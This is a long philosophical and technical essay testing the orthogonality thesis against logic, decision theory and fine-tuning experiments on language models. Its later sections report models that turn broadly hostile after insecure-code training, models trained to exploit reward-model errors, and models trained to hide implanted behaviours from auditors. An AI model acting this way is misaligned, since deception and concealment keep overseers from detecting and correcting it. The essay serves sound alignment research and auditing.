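Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for three days, and it can also rewrite itself after the first day to give every possible state a score of 1,000. If it judges the future by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 30 and rewriting itself scores 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, rewriting itself scores 2,010. An agent of the second type would give itself the easiest goal it could find.

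One of the paper's authors replied that they claim only that means-rationality permits an agent to abandon its goal, and don't assume that the agent wants an easier one. He accepted that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. Part of the dispute seems to be about what it means to serve a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

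If Southan and colleagues are right, we can't assume that every rational agent will protect its goal. But the strong thesis requires only that a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal without being defective, and an agent isn't defective for doing something that rationality permits. A designer could build the machine to judge the future by its present goal, and this instruction is the same whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure diseases.

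### Agents that trust their successors

An agent that wants to keep its goal may be unable to. When it rewrites itself or builds a more intelligent successor, it has to make sure the new agent pursues the same goal. The simplest formulas for agents with arbitrary goals leave this problem out, because those agents can't modify themselves. Arbital acknowledges that these formulas alone don't rule out the possibility that self-reflection somehow undermines the strong thesis.

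Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent is willing to build a successor with the same design and goal, that successor can build another, and so on, like a pattern of identical tiles.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that its action serves its goal G, and it is considering building a successor that works the same way. It can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor may face situations the agent hasn't thought of. Instead, the agent has to prove that whenever the successor proves an action serves G, the action does serve G. If both use the same proof system, T, the agent has to prove within T that T's proofs can be trusted.

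A result in logic called Löb's theorem prevents this. It applies to any statement φ and any system T that can do a reasonable amount of arithmetic:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

If a formal system T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

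An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, it could start with 100 extra axioms, each stating that the base system plus the earlier axioms is reliable. It could then use the last axiom to approve a successor that has only the first 99. But each generation would lose another axiom, so none would be left after 100 generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, but these had their own drawbacks.

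Later researchers let agents rely on probabilities instead of requiring proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns increasingly sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't proved, and learns to rely on its own future probabilities. The self-examining agents that Arbital cites also keep their preferences while uncertain about logic, though their designs are very slow.

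The obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found doesn't depend on the goal. Löb's theorem would cause the same problem whether G in their argument stood for making paperclips or protecting people. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the obstacle therefore doesn't count against the strong thesis. Arbital concludes that there is "no hint from this work that Orthogonality is false".

That is fair, but the work could hardly have produced such a hint, because its proofs treat the goal as a symbol with a fixed meaning and assume that a successor with the right symbol has the right goal. A real agent might have to retrain parts of itself and then check what they had learned to do. Christiano's worry about sensory signals applies here too, because a part retrained to increase the number of paperclips might instead learn to produce convincing images of them.

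Some goals might survive retraining better than others. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the strong thesis is true, an agent can stay at almost any point in this space. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the same moral goal. There might instead be a moderate number of stable goals, with agents that start elsewhere drifting towards one of them. An agent that started with the goal of making paperclips could then lose it through small errors in retraining, without ever judging it worthless.

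## Whether goals can be separated from beliefs and concepts

Defenders of the strong thesis usually picture an agent with beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and a separate utility function, which stays the same. Jessica Taylor doubts that real agents divide this way. If she is right, making an agent more intelligent will also change what it wants, even if the agent never judges its goal to be worthless.

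### Between independence and convergence

Taylor places her view between the strong thesis and the view of the philosopher Nick Land. Land describes a diagonal between intelligence and goals, whereas Bostrom describes two axes at right angles. Taylor didn't see an exact formulation in Land's work, so she supplied one: final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases.

She rejects this because even ideal reasoning leaves some things open, including the utility function and the agent's starting probabilities for claims that no evidence can test. She thinks something like a paperclip maximizer is probably possible, but she also rejects the strong thesis. Her obliqueness thesis holds that gains in intelligence change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same values. In her view, an agent doesn't split neatly into beliefs that every intelligent agent would come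 to share and values that no amount of thinking would change.

Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, which is close to full convergence. A commenter on her post suspected the angle was about 60 degrees. She admits that it is unclear what her number measures, so no one can yet tell which guess is closer.

Her thesis is about what agents tend to be like, whereas the strong thesis requires only one good design for each tractable goal. If agents' values tend to change, this counts against the absolute reading only if preventing the change would make an agent larger, slower or worse at reflecting. The comparative reading is easier to challenge on these grounds, since some goals may be more likely than others to change as an agent learns.

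### Inconsistent preferences

In a complicated environment, no agent has enough computing power to calculate expected utilities exactly, so agents have to use shortcuts, which may make their preferences inconsistent. Taylor expects agents' preferences to become more consistent as they become more intelligent, partly because others can exploit an inconsistent agent, for example by charging it for three swaps that leave it with the fruit it started with. If so, intelligence and values wouldn't vary independently, because it would be awkward to combine very low intelligence with perfectly consistent preferences, or very high intelligence with very inconsistent ones.

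This argument concerns the form of an agent's preferences, not their content. Consistency rules out circular preferences, but it doesn't favour maximising happiness over maximising paperclips. Defenders of the thesis already exclude circular preferences, so they can accept that a highly intelligent agent wouldn't have them.

They can also deny that an unintelligent agent must have an incoherent goal. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and one that looks twenty moves ahead can both aim at checkmate. The weaker program may rank one position above another and reverse the ranking a move later, but only because it estimates its chances of winning poorly.

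A chess program has its goal written into it, though, and a mind produced by evolution or training may not. Such a mind has to settle conflicts among its preferences as it becomes more consistent. Someone who values both honesty and kindness, for example, may have to decide which matters more when they clash, and another equally clever person may decide differently. This is a good reason to expect the values of minds with conflicting preferences to change. But a designer who wants a paperclip maximizer can begin with a consistent goal, leaving no conflict to settle.

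### Trading beliefs for values

In the argument from payment, a strange belief leads an agent to make the same choices that a strange value would. Taylor gives a general method for exchanging beliefs and values in this way.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks it is equally likely to be in a world where steel is plentiful or one where plastic is plentiful. It can build a steel plant or a plastic plant, which would yield these numbers of paperclips:

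| | Steel world | Plastic world |
|---|---|---|
| Steel plant | 100 | 20 |
| Plastic plant | 40 | 60 |

The expected scores are 60 for the steel plant and 50 for the plastic plant, so the machine builds the steel plant.

A second machine gives the plastic world twice as much weight. Its probabilities are therefore 1/3 for the steel world and 2/3 for the plastic world. It also gives everything that happens in the plastic world half the score. Its calculation is

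- steel plant: 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 10 = 40
- plastic plant: 1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 30 = 33.3

Both totals are two thirds of what they were, so the second machine makes the same choice. The same thing happens with any number of worlds. If k(w) is the factor by which the second machine multiplies the weight of world w, then

P′(w) × U′(outcome, w) = [k(w) × P(w) / Z] × [U(outcome) / k(w)] = P(w) × U(outcome) / Z

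where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factor k(w) cancels out, and Z is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans never changes. The two machines would still agree after seeing the same evidence, because the factor cancels in the updated probabilities too.

One could describe all agents as wanting the same thing, a high value of some quantity, and differing only in their beliefs about what produces it. Taylor thinks the strong thesis is unlikely to hold for beliefs, since an intelligent agent can't believe just anything. She argues that if differences in values can be redescribed as differences in beliefs, the thesis is unlikely to hold for values either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument about inconsistent preferences.

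The exchange requires the new utility to depend on the world as well as the outcome. The first machine gives 60 paperclips a score of 60 in either world, while the second gives them 60 in the steel world and 30 in the plastic world, so the second machine's goal isn't simply to have as many paperclips as possible. Taylor's formula treats the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if the description of the outcome includes the world it happened in. If the score can depend only on the number of paperclips, changing the probabilities will change the machine's choice in some possible situation.

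In *probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski describes a more thorough kind of exchange between probabilities and utilities, which he traces to Vladimir Nesov and to earlier work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In Scott Garrabrant's way of drawing it, each event is an arrow on a graph. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its vertical length is the probability times the expected utility, so its slope is the expected utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. As long as no arrow goes past the vertical, the steepest arrow stays the steepest, so the agent makes the same choices.

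Demski's example is a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth +1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth +0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The worlds are equally likely, so the traveller goes left. He still goes left after a 30-degree rotation. But if the two paths also start with equal probabilities, the rotation makes his probability of being in Right World about 75% if he goes left and about 31% if he goes right. His choice of path is now evidence about which world he is in, even though it can't affect that.

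One commenter couldn't make sense of this, and Demski agreed that it was weird. Another preferred to keep belief and utility separate by starting with rules for consistent belief, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did, and then adding utility. Demski acknowledged that some axioms, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, make the rotation impossible, but he thought they were "cheating to rule it out".

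This dispute doesn't matter much for the strong thesis. Although 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, we can still choose to write it as 3 × 4. Similarly, a programmer who puts a paperclip count in one file and a set of starting probabilities in another has built a machine with separate beliefs and values, even if a machine with different files could behave the same way. In practice, the two machines' beliefs also grow closer as they learn. If the evidence favours the steel world by a million to one, it hardly matters that one machine began by doubling the weight of the plastic world. The exchange makes a lasting difference to an agent's beliefs only on questions that evidence never settles.

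### What an observer can't tell from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour, even by preferring simple explanations. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what an agent should do. If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can learn more about its rewards by watching it in many environments. But no number of environments is enough if the observer doesn't know which of an agent's actions are mistakes. A machine that guessed a person's reward function and acted on it could incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rationality that they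 didn't learn from observation alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the split exists and ask whether an observer could find it, so their result doesn't show that people really do consist of a planner and a reward function. It also doesn't show that no agent can have such a split. An observer who saw only the behaviour of a machine with an explicit utility function would have the same trouble finding it, although the machine's programmer could read the function.

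Taylor suspects that human goals can't be cleanly separated from beliefs. The regions of the brain affect each other in ways that nobody fully understands, and something that looks like a value may also contain what the person has learned about the world. People also change their values partly by talking about them. Someone who calls himself selfish at heart can start calling himself altruistic at heart and still behave in much the same way, because most behaviour serves either goal. Taylor accepts that none of this rules out a superintelligence whose goals are cleanly separated from its beliefs. The lack of a clean separation in humans is a bigger problem for a designer who wants to copy human values into a machine than for one who wants a machine to make paperclips.

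She also points to designs that start with a clean split between goals and beliefs but might not keep it. Some proposed systems search through enormous numbers of programs to find good predictors. One of those programs might be a capable agent with its own goal, and use its predictions to take control of the whole system. AI safety researchers call such programs optimization daemons. Taylor concludes that a successful split, if there is one, will look very different from the obvious one. A commenter was confident that a designer could build a kind of immune system against daemons. Neither showed how much computing power this defence would take, or that it would take more for a machine with the goal of making paperclips than for one with a benevolent goal.

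### Values in a market for beliefs

Taylor's main model of limited reasoning is logical induction, a method she developed with Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a belief's consequences as of the belief itself. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from the basic truths of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners need time to work out the digit, and until then they need a sensible guess.

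The method works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program's probability for the statement is the price at which it has to buy and sell the share. A theorem prover slowly produces proofs, and many simple trading programs bet against the prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem prover reached the proof, make 50 cents on every share. A program satisfies the logical induction criterion if no reasonably fast trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. Such a program will eventually give about a 10% probability to the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digit.

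Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Their prices don't have to settle at 0 or 1, and can settle at different values in two programs that satisfy the criterion. Taylor takes this as evidence against full convergence.

But the program can't always keep the prices it starts with. Suppose the theorem prover shows that A or B is true, but can never prove either one separately. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents pays five dollars for shares that must together be worth at least ten. To stop such trades, the program has to raise its prices until they add up to about a dollar or more. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the probabilities of an unprovable statement and its negation also have to add up to 1. And no one can generally know in advance which statements will turn out to be unprovable.

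So Taylor finds nothing in logical induction that could serve as a fixed set of values. A designer could add symbols for the utility of each outcome, but the program would treat statements about them like any others. It would keep revising its estimates of what is valuable to make them more consistent and plausible. These values would change with further computation and would not necessarily end up the same in every program.

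In the comments, one reader objected that the strong thesis already allows for unprovable statements. If the best way to achieve a goal depends on such a statement, the difficulty is part of the goal's tractability, and people paid by aliens to pursue the goal would face it too. He added that people can act sensibly without a proof. If someone showed that a famous open problem had no provable answer, most experts would probably keep acting on the answer they now consider likely. Taylor replied that she was arguing against both extremes. The reader said he had misread part of her argument, and neither of them pursued the point about tractability. That point is a good answer when the uncertainty is about how to achieve a goal, but not when the program is revising the goal itself.

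A defender can answer that second case by defining the utility symbols. Suppose U is a program that counts the paperclips in a complete description of an outcome and always finishes its count. The statement "U gives this outcome a score of 7" can then be proved or disproved, so the logical inductor will eventually get it right. Its estimates of U will improve while U stays the same. The values in Taylor's example drift because the designer never defined the symbols.

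Garrabrant and colleagues also warn that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Most of its good properties appear only after an unspecified, possibly enormous, amount of computation. Because the algorithm models belief without a goal, it is weak evidence about whether an agent's goal can stay fixed.

In another comment, Taylor allowed that tractability might be too narrow for her point. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life probably won't have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't admire an elegant proof. These examples show that some goals require a minimum of understanding, as Bostrom accepts, but not that an agent with more understanding than its goal requires will lose the goal.

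### When the concepts change

A program that counts paperclips in a complete description of an outcome has to recognise the terms the description uses, and a more intelligent agent may describe the world in new terms. Taylor argues that this connects intelligence to values, because agents state their goals in terms of an ontology (the things and properties they take to exist) and replace that ontology as they learn.

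Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that things were supposed to release as they burned. If a machine built at that time had the goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible, it would learn from modern chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist. It might then store coal, which the old chemists considered rich in phlogiston, or remove oxygen from the air, because they thought of oxygen as air without phlogiston. Or it might conclude that every possible outcome scores zero, so it has no reason to do anything. Even if it knew all of chemistry, it couldn't settle by experiment which of these to choose.

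de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not mention them at all. An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own sensory data, as AIXI's does. de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about what happens in the world and the agent might tamper with its own data.

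He proposes translating each state in the new ontology into the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The agent scores a new state by averaging the scores of the corresponding old states. A computer searches for a translation that keeps predictions intact. Translating a state into the old theory, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should introduce as little error as possible. The same should hold in the other direction.

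de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, the computer matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the extra position in the middle to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

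Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same method would give the new second position a score of 1 and the middle position a score of about 0.5, although the old goal had no such intermediate case. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large ontology.

Taylor knows this paper and doesn't find such solutions satisfying. New theories in physics haven't simply added detail to old ones, which would have made translation easy. The old concepts have to be distorted to fit the new theory. An agent could choose the translation that distorts them least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. One commenter replied that the lack of a solution so far is very weak evidence that there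 is none, and that there might be a general method for moving from any ontology to any other.

De Blanc's own example is also somewhat reassuring. Physicists replaced classical physics but still talk about temperature, which they can define in quantum theory. Engineers who know that steel is mostly empty space still make bridges from it. Many everyday concepts survive as useful approximations even when they disappear from the most basic theory. The concept of a paperclip, roughly a bent piece of wire that can hold papers together, is much more likely to survive a change of theory than phlogiston was.

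A paperclip maximizer would still face hard cases. It might have to decide whether a perfect simulation of a clip holding simulated paper counts as a paperclip. Taylor expects its answers to depend on both its starting assumptions and its later thinking. She suggests that the category "paperclip" seems most relevant at about human intelligence and becomes less natural above that level.

If the old goal leaves some case undecided, the machine can choose whichever answer is easiest to compute and lose nothing by its old standard. Two copies of the machine might choose differently and end up with slightly different goals, which would support Taylor's claim that values change. But an arbitrary choice needn't take much computing, so the absolute reading could still be true. The absolute reading would be less likely to be true if the machine had to keep running an old paperclip recogniser alongside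 its new physics and constantly translate between them. No one has worked out how much computing that would take.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, this work counts against the thesis only if it is harder for some goals than for others. It probably is, but it isn't easier for kind goals. Goals about happiness, freedom or people use concepts at least as vague as "paperclip", and more of them. A machine whose goal was to protect people would have to decide whether a copy of a brain is a person, and whether ten identical copies are ten people. Taylor notes that people who learn physics sometimes feel a kind of vertigo and start to think that free will and morality are fake. A machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi wouldn't have this problem, because a new theory of physics wouldn't change the definition of pi. The main exception would be if moral realism is true and goodness is part of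 the most accurate description of the world. A kind machine's goal might then become clearer as it learned more.

### Symmetries

Some people change their values because they notice that two things they treated differently are alike. Someone may care about a child drowning nearby, realise that distance does not affect how much a child suffers, and start giving money to help children abroad. The philosopher Peter Singer has persuaded many readers with a similar argument. Taylor points out that several unintuitive moral positions are more popular among people who have thought about them a lot. She expects more intelligent agents to notice more such similarities and adjust their values to fit. She says it is hard to describe this as an agent learning new facts while its values stay constant.

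A change in goals can sometimes be described as a change in belief. Someone who starts giving to charity abroad may have cared about suffering all along and failed to notice how much of it was far away. Taylor is right that this doesn't fit every case, since people who favour their own children over strangers often know that the strangers suffer too, and some of them still change their minds. But people who accept an unusual moral view are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so its popularity among those who have thought about it doesn't show that thinking led them to it.

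An agent can notice that two things are alike without caring about them equally. Parfit's man knows that Tuesdays are like other days, but he still doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If greater intelligence did push agents towards more symmetrical values, a paperclip maximizer would have less to adjust than most people. It already values every paperclip equally, wherever and whenever it exists, while people care especially about their friends, their families and their own futures.

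### World models in general agents

Results about general agents give some support to the view that the same beliefs can serve many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Each action leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or doing either of two such tasks. The depth n of a goal is the number of such steps it requires. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

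Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see what such an agent would do for each goal can work out how its world behaves. The observer offers the agent choices between two incompatible tasks. In a simplified example, the observer wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. One task is to press the lever 100 times and have the door open at most 30 times, and the other is to have it open more than 30 times. If the door opens about half the time, a competent agent will choose the second task. The observer can estimate the probability by changing the number 30 and seeing when the agent switches tasks.

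If the true probability of a result is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. The error is then at most about 0.105 for goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.0105 for goals of depth 5,001. So even an agent that fails quite often must have an accurate model of its world if it can manage very long tasks. It may still be ignorant of rare events, which hardly affect its success. An agent that cares only about the result of its next action needn't have a model.

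Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

This is some evidence against the idea that goals and beliefs can't be separated. An observer recovers a single model of the world from the agent's behaviour across many goals. In principle, that model is enough to work out good policies for any other well-defined goal in the same world. Beliefs can't be exchanged for values here either. The observer knows what each goal is, and a goal depends only on what happens, so utilities can't be adjusted to offset a change in probabilities.

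The theorem doesn't show that an agent has a separate part for beliefs. The information is somewhere in the agent's behaviour, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't establish whether the agent uses it to plan. They also assume that goals are inputs someone can change, which is a large part of what Taylor disputes. An agent with one permanent goal might not be competent at many others, although a paperclip maximizer that could manage long chains of subgoals would have to be competent at a lot of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents, which somewhat reduces the difference between single-goal agents and those the theorem covers.

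The list of possible states also stays the same, so the agent never has to translate a goal into a new ontology. Within a fixed ontology, the theorem makes it plausible that one body of knowledge can serve almost any goal. Whether a particular agent stores that knowledge separately from its goals depends on its internal workings, and two agents that behave identically could differ in this respect.

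## What trained neural networks show

Most of the agents discussed so far are imaginary, but engineers already build one kind of artificial mind, the neural network, in large numbers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits the training examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions.

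Experiments on language models can't settle the strong thesis, which requires only one good design for each tractable goal. Even if every language model learned kindness more easily than cruelty, some other kind of machine might not. Language models are also first trained on human writing, so a goal may be hard for them to learn only because people seldom write as if they had it. It is often unclear whether a model has a final goal or just a habit of giving a certain kind of answer.

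The experiments can test the comparative reading, that no goal suits intelligence better than another, but only for trained neural networks. Suppose two goals are equally long to state and equally easy to achieve, but a network needs half as many examples to learn one as the other. That goal is then easier to instill by training, so the comparative reading is false for networks trained that way, though the absolute reading could still be true.

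### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the OpenAI language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model about other topics, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make money quickly, or argued for wiping out humanity, although nothing like this appeared in the training examples. They called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026.

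For comparison, they also trained one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the misaligned model learned from the deceptive setting of the insecure code as well as from the code itself.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the eight questions, they classed 7.5% of the answers as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. The first model gave its worst answers when asked about its wishes or about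 ruling the world, but it answered almost as well as the secure-code model when a user complained of boredom.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tried 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They trained each on secure and insecure code, usually twice with different random choices, and had it complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The large model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and about hunting the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. But only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both insecure-code runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. All 12 became misaligned by the same measure when trained on reckless medical advice, though questions about safety and harm are closer to bad medical advice than to bad code.

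These results bear on the strong thesis because the training examples didn't require any of this behavior. A model could have fitted them perfectly by writing bad code and staying friendly about everything else. If all goals were equally easy to learn, it would be a strange coincidence that training so often adds hostility to people and so rarely adds an unrelated goal such as collecting stamps.

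### Why a narrow fault can be harder to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gave harmful advice in one field and behaved normally elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the harmful advice alone tended to produce general misalignment. To keep the misalignment narrow, they also had to penalize changes to the model's answers to unrelated questions.

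They then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. They measured efficiency by how well a solution fits the training examples for a given size of change to the weights, and stability by how well it still fits them after further small changes to the weights. The general solution did better on both. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the general solution as "much easier to achieve" than the narrow one.

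Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice and varied how fast its weights changed. Some schedules repeatedly sped training up and slowed it down, which might have moved the model from one solution to another. They looked for runs that fitted the financial advice at least as well as another run but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they asked the models more questions. Usually, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it was.

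The narrow goal may be harder to teach because it takes longer to state, rather than because it is odd, and the strong thesis allows for difficulty that comes from length. "Give harmful financial advice and otherwise be helpful" is longer than "be harmful" because it contains an exception, at least in terms of the concepts the model already has. Someone who wanted a generally malicious model to give excellent advice only about money should face the same difficulty, because they would also have to teach it an exception.

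A paperclip maximizer pursues one goal everywhere, so in this respect it is more like the general solution than like a helpful agent with one strange exception. The efficiency and stability results therefore describe how hard it is to isolate a behaviour from the rest of a mind, whether that behaviour is good or bad.

These results do count against the comparative reading for these networks. General harmfulness is easier to learn because the model already has some representation of it, much as an agent's program is shorter when its goal reuses machinery that the agent needs anyway. This doesn't support the hope that intelligence favours good goals, because the goal that is easier to learn here is a bad one.

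Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate this picture. They saved copies of their models during training and tested each copy on insecure code and on general behaviour. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of their skill at writing insecure code before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, stopping training early would have kept at least 90% of the skill with no detectable misalignment. They couldn't inspect the copies of GPT-4o, so they slowed its training to 3% of the usual rate. This kept 97.7% of the performance on code and removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

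For code, the narrow behaviour comes first and the general one follows if training continues. For medical advice, misalignment appeared on average 38.6% of the way through training, and stopping early never avoided it while keeping 90% of the skill. A narrow solution can evidently be easy to reach but less stable than a general one. How easy it is to reach also seems to depend on how close the narrow behaviour is to other kinds of harm. If the difficulty varies this much between code and medicine, no single experiment can establish how much harder odd goals are to train in general.

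### Does a misaligned model become less able?

If a model had to damage its own reasoning to be malicious, it should do worse on ordinary tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic figures in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier researchers had used to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and hostility to humans, leaving out questions from the same field as the training examples.

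Their score compares the rate r of a bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, as a share of the room it had to rise:

shift = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

If a model deceived people in 50% of its answers before and 70% after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. For 12 of the 13 sets, a model was also trained on the same questions with good answers, and the shift in those models was close to zero.

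They tested ability with school science questions, arithmetic problems and instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. They also recorded how often the models' answers made sense at all. These are the averages over the 13 sets of examples:

| Model | Overall shift | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
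| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The models in the middle of the table are the most informative. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all became considerably worse behaved, but they could still do arithmetic and on average did slightly better on the tests of ability. Ministral-3-14B lost the most ability, and its behavior also shifted the most. Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence, since a confused model gives some of the same wrong answers as a dishonest one.

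The fall in coherent answers is stronger evidence against the strong thesis, which would be better supported by a malicious model that always made sense. Domingues and colleagues think the fall is a side effect of fine-tuning, because it doesn't closely follow the amount of misalignment. Qwen3-8B lost more coherence than Ministral, but its misalignment increased less than half as much. The figures compare each model only with itself before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the harmful examples caused the fall or whether training on any narrow set of examples would have done the same.

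Qwen3.8-27B, in the last row, hardly changed, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method couldn't reach much of it. The method adjusts a model through small added components, and this model's unusual design left 48 of its 64 layers without them in the part that combines information from different words. Its values may therefore have been no firmer than the other models' values.

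"Misaligned" also covers several different conditions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. If training only increased a single tendency towards evil, these profiles should have matched much better. Models probably learn a family of related harmful behaviours easily, rather than one general trait, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model can already play. Others emphasise the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself.

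### Models with implanted objectives

Emergent misalignment is an accident, but researchers have also given models strange objectives on purpose, to practise finding them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that they had left out of this training. Four teams tried to find out what was odd about the model, and three succeeded.

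This is a good example of an arbitrary objective because nobody values chocolate in every recipe for its own sake. The model also applied the underlying idea to new cases, which it wouldn't do if it had only learned a fixed list of habits.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did something similar on a larger scale. They gave 14 hidden behaviours to versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta. The behaviours range from flattery and self-promotion to a concern for animal welfare, a habit of defending objects, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways:

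- by fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour while the other half were ordinary
- by fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had displayed the behaviour.

Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, again in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. To measure how well the implanting had worked, they tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama did, even after learning to conceal it.

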